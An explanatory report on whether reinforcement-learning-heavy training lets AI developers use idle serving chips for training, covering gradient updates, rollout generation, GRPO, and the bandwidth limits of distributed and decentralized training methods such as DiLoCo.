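# Whether Reinforcement-Learning-Heavy Training Turns AI Serving Hardware into a Training Resource

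## How language models are trained and served

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use their chips for training and serving. Training changes the model, while serving, also called inference, runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce the attempts, which is much like serving. A developer also needs a serving fleet (all the chips it keeps available to answer users) large enough for the busiest hour of the day, so part of the fleet is spare in the daily trough, when user demand is lowest. Whether those spare chips can add to training depends on what each kind of computation requires of a chip.

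### Tokens, weights and the gradient update

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. *CacheGen* (2023) defines a token as a punctuation mark, a word or a part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training finds good values for these weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights to process each token.

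In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text, then used supervised fine-tuning (further training on curated examples), reinforcement learning, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Post-training refers to all training after pretraining.

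All these stages change the weights through the same operation, the gradient update. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides it into three parts. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model and yields its predictions. A formula then turns the gap between the predictions and the desired output into a single number, the loss. The backward pass works back through the model's layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally the optimizer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

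new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

though Adam, the optimizer that the guide uses for its arithmetic, also keeps two running statistics of past gradients for every weight.

Storing those extra numbers usually brings training to sixteen bytes per weight, with two for the working copy, two for the gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for the optimizer's statistics. A model of 70 billion weights thus needs 1,120 gigabytes before it has processed any text, while an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80. The chips must also store the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. Serving the same model at two bytes per weight takes about 140 gigabytes for the weights. Training batches are also large, typically 4 to 60 million tokens per update according to the guide, so the chips that share an update have a lot of work to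 divide and many results to exchange.

### Serving a request

Serving needs only forward passes. There is no backward pass and no optimizer, and the weights stay as they are.

Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the chip processes every token of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before computing the next. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) explains that prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while a decoding step does little arithmetic but must read the weights and the request's stored state from memory. Memory speed therefore limits decoding.

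The stored state is the key-value cache. To choose the next token, the model relates the current token to all the earlier ones, and for this it needs two lists of numbers, keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. Computing them afresh at every step would waste most of the chip's effort, so the serving software keeps them. Anwar and Keshvadi work out the size for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. It has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes:

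32 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 128 KiB per token.

A 4,096-token prompt then occupies 512 MiB of memory. On the 24-gigabyte chip used in the experiments, the model's weights leave at most about 8 gigabytes free, enough for 15 such requests at once. The chip therefore runs out of memory before it runs out of computing capacity.

Larger models and longer texts need more cache memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate about 40 GiB of cache for a single 128,000-token prompt on a model with 70 billion weights. If the model then writes 32,000 tokens, decoding reads roughly 1.5 petabytes of cached data, because every step rereads the whole cache. Requests that begin with the same text have identical cache entries for it, so the software can store those entries once. In Anwar and Keshvadi's example, this sharing raises the number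 of requests from 15 to 139 if nine-tenths of every prompt is common text. Reinforcement learning can also benefit, because all attempts at a task begin with the same prompt.

Serving software also saves work by batching, which means advancing many requests by one token in the same step. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next token. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek served users slowly, at about 20 tokens per second, so that it could batch as many answers together as possible and keep more of its chips for internal use.

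Most services cannot go that far, because they promise a latency target, a response time that nearly all requests (usually 99%) must meet. The target has two parts: the time to the first token, which includes waiting and prefill, and the time for each token after that. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, sets both for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Its interactive test requires the first token within 2 seconds and later ones at no more than 15 milliseconds each, or about 67 tokens per second. Its more lenient server test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) reports that operators often aim near human reading speed, around 50 milliseconds per token. It adds that operators must meet the target at peak demand, so they pay for capacity that they do not need most of the time.

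A developer can run training attempts in larger batches and with slower steps than a user would tolerate, because nobody is reading the output as the model writes it. This holds at least until the delay starts to slow the rest of the training run.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Pretraining data contain the right answer, which is the next token of the text, but reinforcement learning data usually contain only tasks, so the system has to produce its own training signal. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a reinforcement learning system into three parts: a generator, which is the set of chips that run the model on the tasks; an environment, which gives the model something to act on and scores the result; and a trainer, which is the set of chips that compute gradient updates.

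One of their runs, which trained the open model Qwen3-235B on coding problems, shows the sequence. For each update, the trainer needed 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems. A rollout is one complete attempt, including every token the model wrote and all the feedback it received. The generator produced rollouts with the same prefill and decoding used to answer users. When a task required running code, the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and the model received the output as further text. A verifier, which for code typically runs a set of tests, then scored each finished attempt. The trainer ran forward and backward passes over the scored rollouts and changed the weights. It then sent the updated weights to the generator, a step called weight transfer, and the cycle began again.

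How do scores become a gradient? The most common open method is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size just to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, so that the trainer can tell a good result from an expected one. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the yardstick. In its plainest form, the advantage of a rollout is

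advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times, and the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Result of eight rollouts | Group mean | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 5 wrong | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 8 right | 1 | 0 | none wrong |
| 8 wrong | 0 | none right | 0 |

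The trainer multiplies each rollout's contribution to the gradient by its advantage. In the mixed group, the update raises the probability of the token sequences in the three right answers and lowers it for the five wrong ones. In the other two groups every advantage is zero, so the rollouts contribute nothing to the update, even though generating them took as much computation as generating any others.

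DeepSeek's original formula also divided the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they spread. In the mixed group, this would change the advantages to about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that the division weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Some later training runs leave it out, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). A group with equal rewards yields no update either way.

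Groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail produce no update, and they are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts agree is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Eight rollouts agree in fewer than 1% of cases on a problem the model solves half the time, but in about 66% of cases on one it solves 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this reasoning to Big-Math, a set of some 215,000 problems with recorded success rates, and finds that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Developers can respond by choosing tasks of medium difficulty or by sampling more rollouts. With 64 rollouts, the share of groups that produce no update on the 5% problem falls to about 4%, but the model must generate eight times as much text. Chen and colleagues usually see groups of 8 or 16, and report using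 64 for the hard task of writing low-level GPU code. The method requires so much generated text largely because it has to compare attempts with one another.

In synchronous training, the generator completes a batch of rollouts with one fixed version of the weights, and the trainer and generator wait for each other between steps. In asynchronous training, both keep working, and the generator receives new weights while rollouts are still in progress. Some rollouts are therefore stale when they reach the trainer, meaning that they were generated with weights one or more updates old.

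### Three meanings of "training resource"

People can mean different things when they call serving hardware a training resource. The most demanding meaning is that serving chips run gradient updates themselves. They would have to store gradients and optimizer statistics as well as weights, run backward passes, and exchange results with all the other chips that share the update.

A more modest claim is that serving chips generate the data used in training updates. This data includes rollouts and also some pretraining text. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had another model write 5.4 million summaries of court decisions. Patel and AJ made an influential case for this claim in 2025. They argued that generation, unlike pretraining, does not need to happen in one place and can scale with the chips available, so a developer can use serving chips in off-peak hours. They also reported that at least one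 laboratory was already making synthetic data this way on underused serving clusters, and called the extra computation effectively free because the developer has to own the chips for peak demand anyway. However, they did not name the laboratory or give any quantities, and running spare chips still uses electricity.

Serving chips can also help training without contributing to an update. A developer runs its models internally for many purposes, such as evaluating a new version, and some of this work may occupy chips that could be used for training. Moving it to the serving fleet at night frees those chips.

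The answer may well differ for each meaning. A fleet whose chips cannot usefully share a gradient update might still be excellent at generating rollouts. But the extra rollouts would speed up training only if the trainer had been waiting for them. Similarly, taking over evaluations would help only if they had been occupying chips that can run updates.

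## Three views of serving hardware as a training resource

Most people who write about AI hardware accept that reinforcement learning has made training look more like serving, but they disagree about what a developer gains from this. Some expect the two kinds of computation to merge, which would turn idle serving chips into almost free training capacity. Others expect only generation to move to those chips, while a tightly connected cluster still does every gradient update. Sceptics accept that generation can move but doubt that a developer would gain much from it.

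### The line between training and serving is dissolving

Patel and AJ made the fullest case for a merger in June 2025. They are Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. Their reasoning comes down to this:

1. Reinforcement learning is heavy on generation, and developers will spend more and more of their training computation on it.
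2. Generation can run wherever chips are free.
3. Serving fleets are sized for peak demand, so many of their chips stand idle at other hours.
4. Therefore a developer can add to its training with chips it is already paying for, and the extra computation is effectively free.

Patel and AJ were partly forecasting the growth of reinforcement learning, since they wrote that laboratories still spent little on it compared with pretraining. Seven months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, considered the forecast confirmed. They reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains had therefore come from post-training alone.

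They pointed out that one data centre could generate and check synthetic data while another trained on it, and cited Intellect-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained with reinforcement learning on machines around the world. They also saw signs of a merger in how companies were organised. Laboratories used to separate inference for customers from inference for their own use, but OpenAI had combined its research and applied research inference teams, and Anthropic and Google had reorganised theirs.

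Their only direct evidence for the conclusion was the statement that "at least 1 lab" made synthetic data on underused serving clusters. The analysts presumably relied on private contacts, and without a name or quantities an outsider can neither check the claim nor judge whether the practice mattered to the finished model. Synthetic data is also an easier case than reinforcement learning rollouts. A finished model can write it at any hour and the trainer can use it weeks later, whereas rollouts should come from a fairly recent version of the model in training. The statement is a reason to think that one developer had found a use for idle serving chips by 2025, but it does not establish that rollouts could run there as easily.

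*Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) later described a similar system in production at Runway, a company best known for video-generating models. Runway moves GPUs from serving to research each evening and returns them before the morning peak. Like Patel and AJ, Dorsey and Kafonek start from the premise that a fleet large enough for the peak is largely idle at night. Their account is much better evidence, because the engineers who built the system wrote it and explained how it works. But Runway lends the chips to interruptible research jobs in general, so this supports the claim about idle capacity more than the claim about reinforcement learning. There is less evidence about the largest language model developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. That could mean that Anthropic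 trains on serving chips at night, or only that it runs some jobs at cheaper times.

Companies that sell computing capacity have made parts of this argument. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, advertised its webinar *Many Workloads, One Cluster* (2026) by noting that inference GPUs often sit idle overnight. In *Maia 200*, Microsoft announced a chip built for inference and said its Superintelligence team would use it for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, considered training hardware instead, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the largest training sites to generate data and serve users later on.

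Microsoft's statements support the idea that one chip can do several jobs. They are not about the daily trough, since a developer could assign inference chips to rollouts around the clock. Both companies also have a commercial reason to present their hardware as useful for every purpose, because customers hesitate to pay for chips that may sit idle. SemiAnalysis has a smaller stake in the answer because it sells research rather than chips.

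Patel and AJ still expected pretraining to require the largest data centres, with several gigawatts of power, and they considered it an open question how far reinforcement learning could spread out. One could therefore accept most of their premises and draw a more limited conclusion.

### Only generation moves

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLBoost*, are enthusiastic about spare chips. Researchers at several American universities and Google, they built a system that sends rollouts to GPUs whose owner may reclaim them at any moment, while a reserved cluster performs the updates. Among the sources of such GPUs they list the unused capacity that companies hold back for online services. Yet they consider the same chips poorly suited to gradient updates. Their argument, with a last premise on pretraining that Patel and AJ supply, runs as follows:

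1. Rollouts do not depend on one another. If a chip disappears halfway through one, another chip can finish it.
2. Chips that share a gradient update must exchange results with all the others, so updates need a tightly connected cluster that nobody interrupts.
3. A step of reinforcement learning cannot finish before its update does, however quickly the rollouts arrive.
4. Pretraining consists of updates, with no rollouts to send elsewhere.
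5. Therefore spare serving chips can speed up reinforcement learning only until the update becomes the slowest part, and they cannot replace the large sites that pretraining needs.

The third premise limits the gain. Suppose a cluster takes an hour for each step, with 45 minutes on rollouts and 15 on the update. If outside chips produced every rollout instantly, the cluster could complete at most four steps an hour. If the update took 30 minutes, it could complete at most two. For this reason, Wu and colleagues' software limits how many outside chips it uses, even when more are available. A developer could raise the limit by enlarging the trainer, but that requires more tightly connected chips, which the serving fleet may be unable to supply. The developer could also use the surplus chips to make updates better instead of faster, for example by sampling more attempts per task. Whether that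 is worthwhile depends on how much the model learns from the extra attempts.

The argument has had some scrutiny, since Wu and colleagues presented the work at NSDI, a networked systems conference, in May 2026. However, their tests used GPUs rented from a public cloud, so they did not have to share chips with a live service.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Alibaba, propose running some rollouts on serving clusters, which they report leave substantial computing power and memory idle. They would use this idle capacity when a training run needs more than it has, because the need varies greatly from step to step and hiring outside GPUs at short notice is slow and unreliable. The gradient updates would stay where they are.

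NVIDIA (2026) divides the work in much the same way. It describes inference as the process that drives reinforcement learning, and its Dynamo software spreads rollouts over many serving workers, while a separate program that controls training handles optimization, rewards and checkpoints. NVIDIA also warns that the slowest rollout can hold up a step and that workers need new weights throughout the run. In an announcement of joint work with Ineffable Intelligence, a laboratory devoted to systems that learn from experience, NVIDIA describes reinforcement learning as a tight loop that strains memory, serving and the links between chips. If the loop is that tight, even generation may suffer when it moves far from the trainer. But NVIDIA sells the chips, the links and the serving software, so it gains if customers believe that reinforcement learning needs plenty of all three.

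Staff at Modal, a cloud company with idle GPUs of its own to fill, have drawn this boundary and tested it. In *Recycling the World Computer*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin concluded that recycled GPUs best suit highly parallel work that tolerates failures and needs little or no communication between copies. Rollouts fit that description, but ordinary gradient updates do not. The speakers nonetheless went on to push idle GPUs towards large-scale training, so they evidently regarded the boundary as an engineering problem that might be solved. The strength of the generation-only position therefore depends on how firmly physics and software tie updates to fast links.

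### The gain is small in practice

No single author makes the whole sceptical case. It combines reports about the supply of chips, warnings about the supply of tasks, one company's reasons for keeping its systems apart, and a dispute over the returns to reinforcement learning. Several of these authors would probably reject the conclusion. Put together, the argument is:

1. Serving capacity is scarce, and a developer can sell or rent out much of what it does not need.
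2. More rollouts require more sandboxes and more good tasks, and idle GPUs provide neither.
3. A model in training is usually unreleased, and running it on the serving fleet creates risks for its weights and for the users' service.
4. Each additional rollout improves the model less than the previous one did.
5. Therefore spare serving chips add little to training, even if every rollout could run on them.

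The evidence of scarcity is strongest for Anthropic. Axios reported in April 2026 that the company's servers were not keeping up with demand and that customers faced usage limits and outages. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers than buy too many chips. A developer that buys too few chips for peak demand will have fewer to spare when demand is low, particularly if its usage limits push some users into the quiet hours. But a developer can be short of chips at the peak and still have idle ones at night. Anthropic limited use during peak hours specifically, which suggests that its capacity was less strained at other times.

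The value of idle serving chips for training also depends on the size of the serving fleet. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If, for illustration, half of that serving capacity had been idle on average, the idle share would have accounted for less than a sixth of total compute spending. For a company with such a budget, borrowed serving chips could supplement a research programme but not transform it. They could matter more to a company that spends most of its compute budget on serving.

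Spare capacity is effectively free, as Patel and AJ called it, only if nobody else would pay to use it. According to VentureBeat's *The team behind continuous batching says your idle GPUs should be running*, FriendliAI now fills idle GPUs with paid inference and withdraws as soon as the owner needs them back. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, some AI startups are quietly looking for tenants. Wherever such a market works, a developer that uses its spare hours for rollouts gives up the income those hours could have earned. Both reports also weaken the claim of scarcity, because developers must have idle servers to rent them out. However, FriendliAI and the brokers earn money when owners conclude that their chips are underused.

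A developer may also find spare time on the chips it already uses for reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that these chips sit idle because a few rollouts run much longer than the rest, tools stall, and rollouts and updates need different amounts of hardware. They argue that rearranging the work within a single training job cannot remove this waste. Lamba and Kamal (2026), in *Minimize idle accelerators*, propose on behalf of Google Cloud that several reinforcement learning jobs take turns on the same chips. Google Cloud rents out such chips, so it has an interest in showing that they can stay busy. Still, a developer that recovers these idle hours first avoids any conflict with its users and needs less from the serving fleet.

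The analysts who wrote of free compute also give the sceptics evidence that tasks are scarce. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel argued that reinforcement learning needs a steady stream of problems, most of which people must build from scratch, often with great effort, whereas pretraining could draw on the whole internet. A copy of a single website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000. Patel and AJ had already noted that most environments run on servers without GPUs, so idle GPUs do not supply the machines needed to run a model's code. The shortage of problems does not set a fixed limit on generation, however. Kourabi and Patel also observe that harder tasks need more rollouts each, so the same number of problems can absorb more generation if a developer chooses harder ones.

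Dorsey and Kafonek explain that Runway keeps research and production in separate clusters so that a runaway research job cannot bring down the service its customers use. In return, the company accepts slow transfers of machines between them. NVIDIA's point that workers need new weights throughout a run also raises a worry about theft. If those workers are serving chips, the developer must keep copying an unreleased model to each site that helps, and must protect every copy. That inference goes beyond what either company reports, and it is the least documented part of the sceptical case.

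The claim of diminishing returns comes mainly from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve models at scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that developers have probably made it considerably more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. Even if Ord is right, training on spare serving hardware may still be worthwhile, because a small improvement can justify the expense when the chip time costs little.

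### The facts in dispute

All three positions are compatible with the view that serving chips can generate some useful training data. Choosing between them, or deciding how much of each to accept, depends on ten questions of fact:

1. Why do gradient updates need tightly connected chips, and could slower links ever carry them? The case for moving only generation rests on the answer.
2. Do older game-playing systems, which put acting and learning on different machines, offer a precedent for language models?
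3. How much of the computation in reinforcement learning is generation? The larger its share, the higher the ceiling on what outside chips can add.
4. How many serving chips are idle, for how many hours, and what could they earn instead?
5. Can rollouts share chips with user requests without breaking the latency target? If they cannot, a developer has to move whole machines back and forth, as Runway does.
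6. Do rollouts remain useful when they come from distant sites or from weights that are several updates old? NVIDIA's tight loop and Prime Intellect's scattered machines point in opposite directions.
7. Do sandboxes, verifiers and CPUs run short before GPUs do?
8. How much can a serving fleet contribute through distillation, synthetic reasoning traces and records of user sessions? The unnamed laboratory that Patel and AJ described was producing synthetic data, which makes fewer demands on timing than rollouts.
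9. How much capability do extra rollouts buy, and how quickly do the gains shrink?
10. How should anyone count training compute when serving chips contribute to it? Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference on governance depend on whether it serves outside users or feeds a training programme inside the laboratory. A fleet that does one by day and the other by night makes that distinction harder to draw.

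## Why gradient updates need tightly connected chips

Rollouts of a large model also need some tightly connected chips, because no single chip can hold all the weights. But each rollout uses only the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model, whereas all the training chips must communicate at every step of an update. This is why Wu and colleagues sent only rollouts to spare chips.

### Splitting one model across chips

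A large model has to be split across chips because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Training takes sixteen bytes per weight and serving takes two, so a model with a trillion weights fills at least 200 H100 chips in training and 25 in serving. Chips that hold different parts of the model have to pass each other activations, the intermediate results that one part computes and another needs.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how long this takes for DeepSeek's model of 671 billion weights. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only nine of them. Because the experts sit on different chips, every chip has to send its tokens out to the right experts and collect the results. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. For 32 tokens, one layer's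 exchange comes to

32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes.

This takes 121 microseconds over a standard cluster link of 400 gigabits per second, and 6.7 microseconds over the 900-gigabyte-per-second links that join 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks. The delays add up across the model's 61 layers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the slower link would cap the model at 67 tokens per second for each user, while the faster one would in theory allow about 1,200.

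That calculation was for serving, so a fleet that serves large models already has fast links within each group of chips. Training adds a backward pass, which sends gradients through the same layers in reverse and roughly doubles the traffic. Both passes need fast links within the group. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, the 6-megabyte exchange would take 0.8 seconds, or nearly 50 seconds for 61 layers. Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, so two crossings of that distance per layer would add 0.6 seconds to each forward pass.

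A developer can reduce the traffic by giving each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, so that activations cross the slow link only between runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains why this works better for larger models: as the lists of activations get longer, the data to send grow in proportion to their length, while the computation grows with its square. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on scattered machines, also compressed the activations up to a hundredfold and trained a model of 7.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model, on a network of volunteers' computers.

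### Adding up the gradients

After fitting one copy of the model onto a group of chips, the developer adds more groups, each with its own copy, and each copy computes a gradient on its share of the batch. This is called data parallelism. The copies must average their gradients before changing their weights, so that they all make the same change. If each copy used only its own gradient, the copies would have slightly different weights after one step, and the average of their next gradients would no longer be the exact gradient of any of them.

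The exchange makes every copy wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that one slow group delays the whole computation, and that a failure can force the system to repeat the step. If the owner of a serving chip reclaims it in the morning, the effect is the same as a failure. Wu and colleagues also note that spare GPUs are often scattered over partly occupied servers and different racks, so their traffic has to cross the busiest parts of the data centre's network.

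### The size of a gradient and the size of a rollout

A gradient contains one number for every weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each copy of a model with a trillion weights produces a 2-terabyte gradient at every step. A rollout of 32,000 tokens takes up 256 kilobytes, about one eight-millionth as much. Each token needs four bytes to identify it and another four for its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it), which the trainer may need for the update.

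| Link | One gradient (2 terabytes) | One rollout (256 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 megabits per second | 3.1 days | 34 milliseconds |
| Ordinary link between data centres, 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Cluster network, 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 5 microseconds |
| Links within a rack, 900 gigabytes per second | 2.2 seconds | 0.3 microseconds |

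These times assume one link at full speed and leave out the delay from distance. An update needs many rollouts, which makes the comparison for a whole step less extreme but hardly changes the conclusion. The 512 rollouts that Chen and colleagues used for each update would total 131 megabytes at this length, and even the home connection could deliver them in about 17 seconds. Generators also need fresh weights, which take as much space as the gradient, but the trainer can start its next step before they arrive.

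Even 40 seconds would be far too long for a cluster to wait at every step. Real systems avoid the wait by sharding, which means dividing the gradient among the chips so that each exchanges only its own part. If each of 1,000 chips holds 2 gigabytes and has its own 400-gigabit link to the matching chip in another copy, the exchange takes 0.04 seconds. The copy still sends 2 terabytes, but over 1,000 links at once. Sharding solves the problem inside a cluster, where every chip has a fast link. It does little between two buildings that share one 5-gigabit line, because all 1,000 shards must cross that line and the exchange again takes 53 minutes. To finish in one second, the line would have to carry 16,000 gigabits per second.

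A company with enough network capacity between its sites can therefore share an update across them. Google has trained this way, according to the notes in *multicluster training*. It put one copy of the model in each superpod, a large block of its own AI chips, and ran data parallelism across superpods in different data centres. The same notes quote Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who considers training across data centres inevitable at the scale models are reaching. In principle a serving site could join such a run at night, but it would need a large block of idle chips with fast links to one another and far more bandwidth to the other sites than user requests, which are mostly text, would justify.

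### Synchronizing less often

Developers could also make the copies communicate less. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It adapts an idea from federated learning, a way of training on data that stay on many people's own devices. Each copy, or learner, takes a number of ordinary steps on its own data without consulting the others. The learners then compare how far their weights have moved:

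outer gradient = average over learners of (weights at the last exchange − weights now).

A second optimizer treats the learners' average weight change as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights, from which all learners start again. If the learners exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth of the data.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but that the loss grows with the number of learners. Going from one learner to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, a run with 10,000 learners would need about six times the computation of a centralized one. *Can Model Merging Improve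 Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) responds to this weakness by looking for better ways to combine the learners' results.

Compression reduces the data further. Douillard and colleagues cut each number exchanged from 16 bits to 4, and the model's error on held-out data rose by 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. The learners can also send the model in fragments while they keep computing, which removes most of the waiting.

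In the trillion-weight example, a 4-bit exchange is 0.5 terabytes, which would take 800 seconds to send over the 5-gigabit line. If the learners exchanged results every 100 steps and each step took ten seconds, they would have 1,000 seconds between exchanges, enough to send everything in the background. This calculation covers only transfer time, and nobody has shown that a model of that size would learn well under such a scheme.

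The strongest published results of 2026 come from the same Google team. In Decoupled DiLoCo, learners no longer wait for one another. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization over the same links. The comparison favors the new method, as the paper acknowledges, because a company seriously planning ordinary training across regions would arrange much more bandwidth.

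The team calculated that ordinary training of a 5-billion-weight model across eight sites, with one-second steps, would need 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The new method with 4-bit compression would need 0.84. If its requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, the new method would need about 170 gigabits per second for a trillion-weight model. The public internet could not reliably provide that, but a company could build it between its own sites.

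Quality held up well at the sizes the team tested. With eight learners, a 9-billion-weight model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on images, against 56.2. With sixteen learners, a smaller model did slightly worse. These results are better than Epoch AI's estimate would suggest, although the largest frontier models have perhaps a hundred times as many weights. All the runs were pretraining, so they don't show how well the method handles reinforcement-learning updates.

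One of the team's experiments resembles the case of idle serving chips. It simulated a day-night cycle in which a run with four permanent learners periodically gained extra ones. The total computation was fixed, and half of it took place while the extra learners were present.

| Extra learners at "night" | Training time, ordinary data parallelism | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
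| 1 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Adding a few helpers slowed ordinary training, because the whole run had to stop while each one received its data and then had to exchange gradients over longer distances. Decoupled DiLoCo matched the best times the set-up allowed. With four extra learners, for example, half of the work goes twice as fast, so the run takes at least 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the original time. Benchmark scores stayed about the same. However, the model had only 2 billion weights, and the experimenters chose when the extra capacity arrived.

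The larger the model, the harder it is for a new learner to join. The learner must receive the weights and two sets of optimizer statistics, which together are three times the size of the model. For a trillion weights that is at least 6 terabytes, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, a large part of any night. Google's system requires a new learner to catch up within 24 steps, so one that big would need a connection of several hundred gigabits per second. It would also need at least the 200 chips that can hold the training state, with fast links among them. With DiLoCo, only the chips within each learner must be tightly connected, rather than the whole cluster, so a serving fleet could help only with blocks of chips at least as large as a learner.

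The other common objections are weaker. Serving chips may be older or slower than training chips, but the team also ran four learners on each of two generations of Google's chips. The slowest learner trailed the fastest by 18% before the team deliberately added more variation. Scores matched those of a run in which all learners waited for each other, as long as the central program paused briefly to let more learners report. Without that pause, the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

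Sudden withdrawals of chips also disrupt decoupled training less. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds overall, eight decoupled learners spent 88% of the time on useful steps. Ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue with the rest spent 58%. Google's announcement instead compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for training that cannot continue without failed chips.

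*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the exchange differently, by requiring only approximate agreement among learners. This keeps chips busier, and the learners converge about as well as with DiLoCo. The method is designed for home-grade connections, so it is aimed at a different user from Google.

### Training over the internet

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied the most extreme version of the idea, in which thousands of strangers pool their chips over the public internet. It first estimated how long a run like DeepSeek-V3's, with about 235,000 updates, would take without any of the methods above. At 60 megabits per second and 32 bits per number, sending and receiving the gradient takes about eight days for each update, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

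With these methods, such training already works at modest scale. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, on scattered machines that computed for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI argues that compressing further and overlapping communication with computation would allow much larger models. It concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, although developers have not yet tested many of the methods at scale or in combination.

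According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was then training a 72-billion-weight model with about 1/300 of the throughput of a leading data centre. If both growth rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

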